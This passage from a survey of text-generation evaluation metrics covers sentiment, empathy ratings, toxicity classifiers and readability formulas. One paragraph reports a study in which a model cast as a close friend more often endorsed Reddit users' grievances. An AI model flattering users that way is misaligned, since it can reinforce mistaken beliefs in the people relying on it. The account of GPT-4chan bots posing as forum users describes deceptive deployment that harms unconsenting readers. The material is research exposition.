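Neither test measured whether the replies were acceptable. Readers can mistake a rude or unhelpful discussion for a human one, or welcome a reply they know came from a machine, so the 39% error rate is only indirect evidence of acceptance.

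### A condolence that scores below an insult

Developers can use affect as a measure of quality only if the score follows people's judgements of the reply. Suppose somebody answers a marriage proposal with "Living with someone like you would be as fun as a root canal." VADER counts "like" and "fun" as positive words and gives the reply 0.70, the same score it gives "I like this, it's fun".

Now suppose a woman tells two friends that her father has died. One replies, "I'm sorry to hear that your father died. Call me at any hour." This scores −0.60 because of the words "sorry" (−0.3) and "died" (−2.6). The other replies, "Great, have a fun weekend." This scores 0.81 because of "great" (+3.1) and "fun" (+2.3). VADER ranks the cheerful reply first, the insult second and the condolence last, while nearly everyone would rank the condolence first.

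Part of the problem is the word list, which doesn't distinguish the feeling a text expresses from the events it mentions. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) documents the same problem with clinical stories that convey emotions without naming them. VADER still scored these stories differently from neutral ones because of words such as "death" and "died". A good emotion classifier might detect the sympathy in the condolence and the contempt in the insult.

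It would still correctly rate "Great, have a fun weekend" as cheerful. The reply would be fine if the woman had said she had finished her exams. As with DialoGPT's reply about the plot, a score computed from the reply y alone would be the same for both messages, so the score has to be a function f(x, y) that also depends on the message x.

Comparing the scores with those of human replies to the same message accounts for some of this context. Most people would answer the news of a death with condolences, whose VADER scores are often negative, so the 0.81 would stand out. But "He died, and I'm not sorry" would not stand out, because its score of −0.52 is close to that of the condolence. The insult would also be hard to distinguish by score from delighted acceptances of the proposal, since "I'd love to" scores 0.64. DialoGPT's "I don't need your love" would be easier to detect, because VADER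 reverses the sign of "love" after "don't" and gives the phrase −0.52.

### Ratings that use the conversation

Language models can rate a reply together with the message it answers. *Sentipolis* (2026), a study of simulated social interactions, prompts a model to score conversations from 0 to 10 for emotional appropriateness. Mismatched emotions should score low, as should flat responses when the situation calls for feeling. Such a rating could penalise the cheerful friend's reply without penalising the condolence.

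*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) examines how far such ratings can be trusted, using 200 conversations in which one person shares a problem and another offers support. Three experts, a varying number of crowd workers and three language models answered 21 questions from four rating schemes. The questions included whether the supporter had validated or dismissed the other person's emotions.

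The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The median kappa over the 21 questions was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between Gemini 2.5 Pro and the experts' median rating, and 0.33 between crowd workers and the experts' median rating. A median of three ratings is less noisy than one person's rating, so Gemini's slightly higher figure does not show that it rates better than an expert.

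Gemini did worst on questions that matter a great deal for acceptance. One was whether the replies seemed appropriate to the conversation and on topic. Agreement on this was 0.44 to 0.58 between pairs of experts and 0.56 between crowd workers and experts, but only 0.23 between Gemini and experts. Another was whether the supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions. Pairs of experts agreed on this at 0.35 to 0.51, compared with 0.17 for Gemini and experts. A developer who relied on Gemini's generally good ratings of empathy could therefore miss cold or irrelevant replies.

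Agreement with experts also doesn't show that the person who receives a reply would accept it. For some questions, Kumar and colleagues had ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six of these questions, crowd workers agreed with those ratings more closely than experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. This may partly be because recipients and crowd workers both give generous ratings. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) reports a similar disagreement over a chatbot that coaches people to exercise. Gemini rated a deliberately unempathetic version lower on all three dimensions of empathy, but some participants thought that version expressed the most empathy.

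### Matching people and avoiding harm

The gap in affect may or may not be a fault, depending on what the generator is for. Social scientists who simulate a political forum need about as much anger as the real forum contains. Bouleimen and colleagues warn that models that are bad at producing emotionally charged text are a poor basis for studying online conflict. For this purpose, researchers should compare the whole distribution of affect with the human one and penalise differences in both directions. By that measure, GPT-5.2's excess of positive sentiment is an error, even if its comments are pleasant.

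A developer of an assistant has little reason to copy people's anger, and copying human affect could make the replies less welcome. In *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026), raters scored the empathy of replies to people seeking support. Three language models received average scores of 4.14 to 4.20, compared with 3.71 for humans with a background in psychology. The developer needs to know how often a reply's affect hurts or misleads someone.

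A one-sided penalty suits toxicity, but sentiment can do harm in either direction. The insult to the suitor is too negative and the cheerful reply to the bereaved woman is too positive, so a rule that penalised only low sentiment would miss the cheerful reply.

A warm reply that suits the user's mood can still be harmful. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 9,000 replies that GPT-5.6 wrote to Reddit users who were venting or asking for advice. The model replied as a close friend, as a therapist, or without a role. Its replies were more comforting in either role than without one. But the friend role made the model endorse the user's account of events and judgement of other people more often, while the therapist role made it do so less often and offer other interpretations more.

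Endorsement can be right when someone has been treated unfairly, but it can also reinforce a mistaken grievance. Chi and colleagues did not measure effects on users. Raters without clinical training found the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful, averaging 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. Their majority votes also missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that two clinically trained annotators had both identified. Two language models that looked specifically for endorsement agreed with the trained annotators' average ratings at kappas of 0.63 and 0.65. The two annotators agreed with each other at only 0.40, so trained people judge even this one behaviour differently.

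## Toxicity scores when the human text is itself toxic

In most of the cases so far, a score showed a close fit because it missed some difference between generated and human text. When the human text is abusive, the two may really match, since a generator that copies an abusive forum perfectly will be abusive too. Giulianelli and colleagues also suggested measuring toxicity, which needs a standard other than what people write.

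### GPT-4chan

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher and YouTuber, released GPT-4chan. He made it by further training GPT-J, an openly available language model, on posts from the "Politically Incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum. Many of the board's users express racist, antisemitic or misogynist views. The training data came from *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, in which Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues (2020) published 134.5 million of the board's posts from 2016 to 2019. They also scored the posts with Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, and 37% scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Text from a model that fitted the board perfectly would score above 0.5 just as often.

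Kilcher called his model "good, in a terrible sense" and tested it on the board. Mellor (2022) reports in *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* that his ten bots posted 30,000 times over two 24-hour periods, about a tenth of all posts on the board. Some users suspected a bot, while others suspected a government agent or a whole team. Mellor reports that empty posts eventually exposed the bots. People on the board sometimes post a picture without text, so the training data contained about 3 million posts with no words. The model learned to leave the text blank but could not attach a picture, so it copied the text faithfully but produced absurd posts.

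Kilcher described the project as a "prank". He argued that users of the board expect bots and foul language, and asked his critics for one concrete case of harm. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, objected that he had experimented on people without their consent, in a forum that minors and members of the targeted groups also read. People also downloaded the model more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face, the site that hosted it, disabled access. The online magazine The Gradient replied that a few days without documented harm prove little, and that the release made it easier to build bots that target particular groups. Hundreds of researchers and developers later signed a statement condemning the deployment. Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?* quotes Dustin Tran of Google Brain, who also opposed the unrestricted deployment but objected to a condemnation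 letter against "a single independent researcher".

Part of this dispute is about whose acceptance counts. The total-variation bound still holds for GPT-4chan. If its posts are distributed like the board's, any group of judges will accept both at nearly the same rate. Regular users of the board might accept most posts from either source, but most other people would reject a large share, and they are the people who would encounter the model outside the board. One person gave it a harmless tweet from her feed, and it replied with a racial slur.

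### From annotators' votes to a score

To build a toxicity classifier, researchers first ask several people whether each of many online comments is toxic. Perspective counts a comment as toxic if it is rude or unreasonable enough that it would probably drive others out of the conversation. A neural network then learns to predict the votes. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained one such network on the fraction t of annotators who had called a comment toxic. For a score s, training minimises

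−t log s − (1 − t) log(1 − s)

which is smallest at s = t. If seven out of ten annotators object to a comment, the best score is therefore 0.7. The score estimates how likely people are to call the comment toxic, and severity doesn't enter into it. A crude insult that every annotator recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half of them overlook.

Researchers disagree about whether a Perspective score of 0.7 really means a 70% chance. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, read it that way because Jigsaw had calibrated the scores. But Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, point out that Jigsaw normalised them on a collection in which half the comments were toxic. If toxic texts make up a share π of some other collection, and the toxic and harmless texts otherwise resemble Jigsaw's, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a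 text with score s is toxic:

odds = s / (1 − s) · π / (1 − π)

When only 2% of texts are toxic (π = 2%), a text that scores 0.7 has a 4.5% chance of being toxic and one that scores 0.95 has a 28% chance, so most high scores are false alarms.

Perspective also scores each text without the conversation around it, so it cannot distinguish an insult from a friendly joke in the same words. Its scores changed over time because Jigsaw retrained Perspective without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study that rescored Gehman and colleagues' prompts with a later version and found that 49% fewer were labelled toxic. A developer who compared a new model's score with an old published one could have mistaken the change in the classifier for progress.

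### Why matching people is the wrong target

Suppose 2% of people's replies are toxic and 2% of a model's replies are too. The model matches the human rate exactly, but if each reply is independently toxic with that probability, a user who receives 25 replies has a chance of 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%, of getting at least one toxic reply.

When toxicity is a yes-or-no label, the Wasserstein distance W is |p − q|, where p is the share of the model's texts labeled toxic and q is the same share for people's texts. The one-sided version W⁺ is max(0, p − q). The table shows both distances for four models, with q = 2%.

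| Toxic share of the model's replies | W, in percentage points | W⁺, in percentage points | Chance of a toxic reply in 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.04% | 1.96 | 0 | 1% |
| 2% | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| 4% | 2 | 2 | 64% |

The model that never insults anyone gets as bad a W score as the one that does so twice as often as people. W⁺ corrects this, but the model with a toxic share of 2% still gets a perfect score of 0 because the limit is the human share. If the human text came from 4chan's board, a model with a toxic share of 37% would also score 0.

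The measure has to be asymmetric and needs a limit that does not come from the human text. One could use max(0, p − c), where p is the toxic share of the generated text and c is the highest share acceptable in the application. *GLaM* (2021), a paper on a large Google language model, compares the toxicity of generated and human continuations but does not treat the human level as good enough. It warns that even one toxic suggestion in 100 is likely to be "very problematic for applications". To keep the chance of at least one toxic reply in 25 at 1%, c would have to be 0.04%, or one reply in 2,500.

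Checking such a low limit is expensive. A developer would need about 7,500 replies with no toxic ones among them to be 95% confident that the true share of toxic replies is below 0.04%. Few teams would pay people to read that many for every new version of a model, which largely explains the appeal of automatic classifiers.

### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman and colleagues created a standard test of how often a model produces something toxic. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages, 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale, and cut each in half. A model continued each first half 25 times, with up to 20 tokens each time. They reported the highest score among each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged across prompts, and the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more.

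For GPT-3, that share was 87% after toxic prompts and 50% after harmless ones. The 50% figure implies that, on average, at least 2.7% of its continuations of harmless prompts scored as toxic. A rate of 2.7% would be enough if it were the same for every prompt, since 1 − 0.973²⁵ is about 50%. If some prompts are riskier than others, the average must be higher, because extra toxic continuations of the same prompt do not raise the share.

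Neither number compares the model with people, which is an advantage for this dataset. By design, half of the original sentences scored above 0.5, but only about a fifth of their first halves did. Many harmless first halves therefore had toxic endings, and a model that matched the human endings would be far more toxic than ordinary web text. *GLaM* notes that the sampling affects its human baseline in the same way.

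However, taking the worst of 25 makes a false positive more likely. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts, a model that never writes anything toxic still has a 22% chance of at least one flag per prompt. Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective with their own judgements on 100 human web pages and 100 GPT-2 outputs. They agreed with it on 88% of the web pages and 80% of the GPT-2 outputs, so the classifier was less reliable on generated text, which is what the test is meant to assess.

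### What lower scores cost

Welbl and colleagues tried three ways to lower a model's score on this test. They removed high-scoring documents from its training data, steered it away from toxic wording as it generated text, and used a second classifier to choose among several candidate continuations. When they combined all three, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt would be flagged as toxic fell from 44% to 1%.

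Human raters confirmed that the detoxified models were less toxic, but after strong detoxification they judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be false alarms. The formula for the odds predicts this, since the real insults disappear while some of the harmless texts that the classifier misjudges remain. For the model with the most heavily filtered training data, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Lowering the score further might mostly remove harmless mentions of gay people.

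These errors come partly from the training labels. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) write that annotators who don't know African-American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, often mistake it for abuse. They add that words for minorities are common in toxic comments because much real abuse targets these groups. A classifier can therefore reduce its training error by treating the dialect and these words as signs of toxicity.

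Welbl and colleagues measured the bias against African-American English by prompting their filtered model with tweets. Perspective flagged at least one continuation for 22% of the prompts in that dialect and for 14% of those in what the researchers call White-aligned English. Human raters found similarly low toxicity in both, although they judged only 100 continuations for each dialect.

A model that avoids whatever the classifier flags also gets worse at handling these kinds of text. Xu and colleagues found that one method of detoxification raised GPT-2's perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. When crowd workers compared continuations of prompts in African-American English, they found that every detoxified model was more likely than the original to change the subject.

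Measures of fit can easily miss this kind of damage. Welbl and colleagues prove a limit for filters that accept every text with a probability of at least ε. Filtering cannot lower the probability of a text of n tokens by more than a factor of ε, so the average log-loss per token rises by at most

−(ln ε) / n

Suppose a filter rejects 99% of all texts about actresses (ε = 0.01), and each text is 100 tokens long (n = 100). The loss on those texts then rises by at most 0.046 per token, compared with the model's usual loss of about 2.4. The model would hardly ever produce a text about an actress, but its perplexity on such texts would be almost unchanged.

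The models in these experiments were much smaller than today's assistants, and developers now use other methods to make models polite, so the effects may differ in size today. The risk remains wherever a developer trains a model against a biased classifier. If the same classifier also grades the result, the developer will not see the bias in the score, as Hartmann and colleagues warn.

### Current classifiers and human raters

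Recent results differ widely by task. *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026) had a language model label messages from game streams, with ten seconds of chat as context. The average kappa was 0.53 between the model and three human raters, and 0.55 among the raters. The model agreed with the raters about as well as another person did, though the sample had only 100 messages.

Agreement is worse when researchers use a classifier to measure something it was not built for. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison of Perspective with human judgements of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. Perspective's F1 score, which combines the share of uncivil tweets it found with the share of its flags that were right, was only 0.33 out of 1 at the best possible cut-off. They also list errors that depend on context: classifiers often wrongly flag reclaimed slurs and replies that object to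 hate speech, and often miss hatred expressed without crude words.

Newer language models make their own errors. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reports that, compared with human raters, Claude models labelling comment threads raised more false alarms the deeper a comment was in the thread. A researcher relying on these labels could conclude that conversations get more toxic as they go on, even if they don't. Evaluations of long chats with an assistant might have the same problem.

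Toxicity scores also depend heavily on the choice of classifier. Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, ran four safety classifiers on the same outputs from five older chat models. Most pairs had a kappa below 0.20, and the highest was 0.38. Some disagreement is expected, because one classifier looks for refusals and another for compliance with harmful requests. But even the two that measure toxicity had a kappa of only 0.33 on the outputs for Gehman and colleagues' prompts.

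Perspective flagged between 0% and 6% of the chat models' replies to the toxic prompts. When Gugg and colleagues asked the models to summarize the prompts instead of continuing them, the share for one Mistral model rose from 6% to 24%. They treat this as a weakness in the models' safety. But a faithful summary of an abusive text may have to mention the abuse, and a classifier that scores only the summary cannot distinguish a description of abuse from abuse itself.

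Perspective will shut down after December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not offer direct support for moving to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that date nobody will be able to repeat the original scoring of RealToxicityPrompts. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which preserves old results but does not provide a way to score new text. They find no full replacement. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and treats profanity as toxic whatever the tone. Newer "guard" models let the user write a definition of harm into the prompt, so two studies can use the same model and still measure different things.

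### Finding unsafe replies in a collection

A developer can compare a whole collection of replies with one known to be safe, instead of scoring replies one by one. Liu and colleagues tried this with CHORD, their coherence measure, by changing its prompt to ask whether a passage is "harmful, unsafe, or toxic". They started with 1,000 safe replies from a chatbot and replaced between 1% and 50% of them with unsafe ones. As a control, they replaced the same number with safe answers to the same questions.

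The table shows how much further unsafe replacements moved the collection from the safe reference than the control did. The unit is the standard deviation of the difference between safe collections. The last column gives the smallest share of unsafe replies that each measure reliably detected.

| Measure | 5% unsafe | 25% unsafe | 50% unsafe | Lowest share detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHORD, safety prompt | 2.3 | 63 | 238 | 5% |
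| CHORD, coherence prompt | 2.6 | 36 | 135 | 5% |
| CHORD, neutral prompt | 1.6 | 33 | 122 | 5% |
| Granite Guardian, a guard model | 2.3 | 14 | 28 | 10% |
| toxic-BERT, a toxicity classifier | −0.1 | 0.9 | 4.3 | none |
| MAUVE with GPT-2 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −2.0 | none |

Even with the neutral prompt, CHORD detected unsafe replies when they made up 5% of the replies, so the large language model's vectors apparently separate safe from unsafe replies even without the safety prompt. The safety prompt did not let CHORD detect a smaller share, but it widened the margin when a quarter or half of the replies were unsafe. Toxic-BERT probably failed because an answer can give dangerous instructions in polite words.

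Liu and colleagues call these results preliminary. A threshold of 5% is far too high for a chatbot, because at that rate a user has a 72% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply in 25. The set-up avoids the problem with GPT-4chan because the reference contains only replies that annotators labelled safe. But the distance is symmetric, so a collection could also move away from the reference by being unusually cautious.

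### Replies that score zero

If people reject every toxic reply and a share τ of a generator's replies is toxic, its acceptance rate is at most 1 − τ. A generator with τ = 0 can therefore have any acceptance rate from 0 to 1. The bot that Adiwardana and colleagues built to answer only "I don't know" and "ok" would pass a toxicity test, and many of Franca and Tong's lists of common words probably would too.

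Detoxification can produce text that insults nobody but that no reader would accept. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a tweet in African-American English ends with the writer telling a man "I might be a Virgin", and one detoxified model continues it with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u". For this reason, *CausalDetox* (2026) has human raters judge toxicity and fluency separately. A fluent, harmless reply can still be about the wrong subject, so raters also need to judge whether it fits the prompt.

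Kilcher defended GPT-4chan with a score that has a similar gap. He reported that the model was more truthful than GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. The Gradient points out that the test counts an answer as truthful if it avoids false statements, even if it is irrelevant to the question. GPT-4chan may have scored well partly by giving irrelevant answers.

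## Readability scores and the judgement of readers

Giulianelli and colleagues also suggested readability as a measure to use in place of distances between texts. Most readability scores are calculated from counts of words, sentences and syllables. Like the distances, these counts leave out most of what a reader needs to judge a reply. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (Cima, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026), people judged replies to toxic comments and gave the worst ratings to the systems with the highest readability scores.

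### The Flesch formula

Rudolf Flesch published the best-known formula, Flesch Reading Ease, in 1948:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Most texts score between 0 and 100, and a higher score means easier text. Take this passage: "The doctor examined my father on Monday. She prescribed some tablets and told him to rest." It has 16 words, 2 sentences and 23 syllables, so the score is 206.835 − 1.015 × 8 − 84.6 × 1.4375 = 77.1.

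Shuffling the words within each sentence gives "Monday my the on father examined doctor. Rest some told she to tablets prescribed him and." The three totals are the same, so the score is still 77.1. If a generator shuffled every human reply in this way, its readability scores would have exactly the same distribution as the human scores, with a Wasserstein distance of 0. Researchers do compare texts on such scores. For example, *PRAIB* (2026) includes Flesch Reading Ease among its measures of how peer reviews by language models differ from those by people.

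The formula also ignores meaning when the word order is normal. CMSWire quotes an example from Ginny Redish, a specialist in web writing, in which "I wave my hand" and "I waive my rights" get identical scores. Among the replies to the marriage proposal, DialoGPT's remark about the strength or weakness of the plot scores 96, while the gentle refusal that begins "Oh, I'm so fond of you" scores 84.

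Flesch based his formulas on 376 reading passages for schoolchildren, each with eight comprehension questions, as Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021) recount in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*. The formulas had to predict the school grade at which children answered at least 75% of the questions correctly. People had written all the passages, mostly without errors, so Flesch had no reason to guard against nonsense. His formulas only had to separate harder from easier sensible text.

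The Flesch-Kincaid Grade Level, which researchers derived in 1975 from tests with 531 members of the US Navy, uses the same two ratios to estimate a US school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

Here a lower number means easier text. The passage about the doctor gets a grade of 4.5, in either word order.

### Better scores for worse text

Researchers have often used this grade to evaluate programs that simplify text. In 2021, Tanprasert and Kauchak argued against this practice and showed how easily a developer could manipulate the grade. They inserted a full stop at a random place in every sentence that five simplification programs produced. This lowered the grade for one program, Dress-Ls, from 5.02 to 1.42. When they also replaced the longest word of each sentence with "the", the grade fell to 0.16.

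The damage had little effect on two other common scores, which compare the output with simplifications by people. BLEU, which measures shared word sequences, fell from 0.237 to 0.171, and SARI, which also takes the original sentence into account, changed by less than 0.004. Random full stops in a tenth of the sentences were enough to give Dress-Ls the best grade of all the programs, and it kept its lead on both other scores. A program that tends to split sentences can gain the same advantage without anyone cheating.

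Human editors had made the same mistake decades earlier. In *Why Readability Formulas Fail*, Bruce, Rubin and Starr (1981) describe a school text that explained how a tree heals its wounds "by growing new bark over the burned part". To satisfy a formula, editors ended the sentence after "wounds" and continued, "It will grow new bark over the burned part." This raises the Flesch score from 77 to 92, but children now have to work out that the new bark heals the tree. One of their conditions for using a formula is therefore that the text was written honestly, without aiming for a good score. A developer who trains a generator on its readability score breaks that condition.

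Early evidence for readability formulas was mixed, even with honest writing. A 1976 review that Bruce and colleagues cite found that formulas agreed with measures such as reading speed or comprehension in 39 of 65 studies. In a 1957 study, 171 naval cadets rated how understandable nine sets of instructions were. Instructions with easier Flesch scores tended to seem harder to the cadets (rank correlation −0.65), though with only nine texts this could be chance.

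### What readers consider readable

*Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 20 metrics on five English datasets. Some metrics are counts, such as the number of syllables or difficult words. Others are formulas like Flesch's, which the researchers call psycholinguistic. The model-based metrics use neural networks, either smaller ones trained to rate texts or the language model Llama 3.3, prompted to give a rating.

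The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs of texts on which a metric and the human labels agree about which text is harder, minus the share on which they disagree, with a correction for ties. The table gives the size of tau for Flesch Reading Ease and for the best metric of each kind.

| Texts | Flesch Reading Ease | Best count | Best formula | Best model-based metric |
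|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 summaries of scientific papers | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 excerpts from digital libraries | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| 897 explanations by GPT-4 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| 117 explanations curated by hand | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 2,295 school science texts | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

The best model-based metric led on every dataset, by 0.24 on the scientific summaries but only 0.06 on GPT-4's explanations. On three datasets, a simple count did better than every readability formula. Such a result can mean little. GPT-4's more advanced explanations tended to be longer, so the number of words alone reached 0.46. For the scientific summaries and the school texts, the labels also record the level that a writer or curriculum intended, which may differ from how readers would judge the text.

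Belem and colleagues sorted the reasons people gave for their judgements of 90 explanations. Wording came up most often, as in "Words like adherence are too advanced for elementary school". People who placed an explanation at elementary level often mentioned its examples and analogies, while those who chose a higher level often mentioned where the topic belongs in the curriculum. Syllable counts partly capture how difficult the wording is, but they can't show whether an analogy helps or whether a reader has met the topic before.

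*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) reports a similar gap for 60 plain-language summaries of research that people had rated for reading ease. The ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.29 with Flesch Reading Ease, 0.16 with the Flesch-Kincaid grade and 0.56 with the best language model's scores. Readers gave one summary 4.05 out of 5, although most formulas put it at college level or above. That summary used the term "acute respiratory distress syndrome" but explained it as "a very serious lung disease". The 60 summaries come from the same collection as Belem and colleagues' scientific ones, so the two studies are not fully independent.

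None of these correlations shows that a metric would give nonsense a poor score. One network that Belem and colleagues tested rates clarity and coherence as well as vocabulary and sentence structure, and its correlation with the labels was 0.00 on both sets of explanations. The researchers suggest that it rated nearly every text the same because the texts were already clear, grammatical and coherent. A dataset without incoherent texts can't show whether a metric would score them poorly.

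Formulas and language models can also differ on the direction of a trend. *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026) applied both to abstracts published between 1987 and 2024 at NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The abstracts became steadily harder to read according to the formulas. The readability ratings from six language models stayed roughly flat until 2022, when writing assistants based on similar models became available, and then rose sharply. The models may simply give higher ratings to the smooth style that such assistants produce.

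Some human readers also seem to favour text edited by a language model. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from papers on language technology. The edited passages contained longer and more complex words, yet 20 experts who compared some of them with the originals found them more understandable overall. This was a pilot study with specialists, who are used to long technical words. Ratings may also differ from how easily people read. *Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (2025) reports that readability formulas and leading language models predicted adults' reading ease poorly compared with the word properties that psycholinguists use to predict reading times.

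### Replies to toxic comments

Cima and colleagues studied counterspeech, replies that challenge a toxic message and try to make the conversation civil again. They collected 128 toxic comments from five Reddit forums about US politics and generated 4,608 replies with Llama 2, a model from 2023, using 36 different setups. Some setups used a version of the model with further training, and some included earlier messages from the conversation or information about the user in the prompt.

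The researchers scored the replies automatically for seven properties. They measured readability with the Flesch score, scaled between 0 and 1, and toxicity with the Perspective classifier. Diversity was higher when a set-up's replies shared fewer words with one another, and relevance was higher when a reply shared more words with the toxic comment. The other three scores measured how much replies differed from the basic model's and how closely they resembled the user's writing.

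Cima and colleagues combined the seven scores into one ranking, chose six set-ups from its top and bottom, and added the basic model. People then rated 20 typical replies from each of these seven systems. One group of 2,444 participants saw only the comment and the reply, while another group of 2,353 also saw the context. Both groups rated from 1 to 5 how relevant, truthful and suitable as counterspeech each reply was, and how likely it was to persuade and to have come from an AI.

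| Set-up | Readability | Diversity | Toxicity | Replies without moderating language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0% |
| Basic model with earlier messages | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.04 | 0% |
| Basic model with earlier messages and user's comments | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0% |
| Trained on Reddit interventions, with user's comments | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 36% |
| Trained on interventions and rebuttals, with user's comments | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.13 | 66% |
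| Trained on rebuttals and ordinary Reddit replies | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 80% |
| The same training, with earlier messages and user's comments | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 91% |

Participants in both groups rated the four set-ups with further training worse than the basic model on every quality except sounding human. But all four scored better than the three untrained set-ups on readability and diversity. They scored worse than the untrained set-ups on toxicity and similarity to the user's writing style, which agrees with the participants' ratings.

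The seven set-ups form 21 pairs, and the two groups of participants ordered 17 of them the same way (Kendall's tau of 0.62). The combined automatic ranking agreed with the first group on 10 pairs (−0.05) and with the second on only 6 (−0.43). A random ranking would agree on 6 or fewer pairs about one time in eight, so these figures are better evidence that the scores were useless than that they reliably ranked the set-ups backwards. When the researchers replaced word overlap with BERTScore, which compares texts using vectors from a neural network, agreement with the second group fell to 3 pairs (−0.71). An earlier paper, *Contextualized Counterspeech* by Cima, Avvenuti and colleagues (2024), gives the same values of −0.05 and −0.43, but it reports the same experiment, so it is not a replication.

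The last column of the table helps explain the ratings. It gives the share of replies that neither tell the user what to do nor appeal to any norm of conduct. When somebody mocked a political slogan, one trained set-up answered, "I think it's more about the color than anything else." This reply has a Flesch score of 78, while a typical line from an untrained set-up, "Everyone deserves respect and kindness, regardless of where they are from", scores 57. The reply about the color sounds like an ordinary Reddit user, but it does not counter the toxic comment. It would also pass a toxicity filter, which would remove about 9% to 13% of the replies from the two set-ups trained on ordinary Reddit replies and leave most of those that do not work as counterspeech.

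This doesn't show that people prefer difficult text, because the untrained set-ups also wrote much longer and more formal replies, and any of these differences could have influenced participants. Their replies averaged 56 to 74 tokens, against 12 to 19 for the trained set-ups. Participants' ratings of single replies agreed at practically chance level (Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.004), so the study supports conclusions about whole set-ups but not about individual replies. By choosing typical replies, the researchers also left out all those with a toxicity score above 0.5, which probably made the trained set-ups look better than they were.

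### Screening text for a known audience

Readability formulas are more useful when writers know who will read the text and only need a warning that it may be too hard. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality recommends this use in *Tip 6. Use Caution With Readability Formulas for Quality Reports*. Writers first estimate their audience's reading level, which is usually three to five years below the last grade they completed. For readers who finished tenth grade, the text should be at about a fifth- to seventh-grade level. If the formula gives a higher grade, writers look for long words and sentences and decide which would cause readers trouble.

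Readability scores are only approximate. According to UXmatters' *Readability Formulas* (2019), one common formula typically gives a grade at least two levels higher than another, and some programs count "2019" as one syllable while others count four. A developer who screens a chatbot's replies should therefore use the same formula and program throughout. Difficulty also depends on the reader, but a formula gives each text a single score. Bruce and colleagues quote a story in Black Vernacular English that is fairly easy for readers who know the dialect and hard for others.

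The developer would screen replies by penalising only those above the chosen grade, much as a toxicity limit applies only to replies that are too toxic. The shuffled sentences about the doctor, which score 4.5, would pass a limit of grade six. So would "Great, have a fun weekend", which scores 0.5, as a reply to a woman whose father has just died. A measure has to depend on word order, as coherence-sensitive measures do, to reject the shuffled sentences. It also has to use the message being answered to reject the cheerful reply.

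## Putting the judgement of adequacy into the measurement

Anyone can tell that "Great, have a fun weekend" is an unacceptable reply to news of a death. Scores for sentiment, toxicity and readability are substitutes for this kind of judgement, but some researchers have made the judgement itself part of the statistic. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019) made an early attempt in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*. Their score, HUSE, combines people's ratings of a text with the probability that the model assigns to it.

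### Telling human text from generated text

HUSE is based on how well a classifier can guess whether a text came from a person or the model, when both are equally likely. Let L* be twice the error rate of the best possible classifier. L* equals 1 minus the total variation distance between the human and model distributions, so it is 0 if people and the model never write the same text and 1 if the model is as likely as people to write any given text.

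Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the best classifier needs only two numbers for each text. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a person wrote reply y to prompt x is

q(y | x) / (q(y | x) + p(y | x))

where q and p are the probabilities that people and the model give this reply. The classifier should guess "human" whenever q is larger than p, and no other information about the text can improve the guess.

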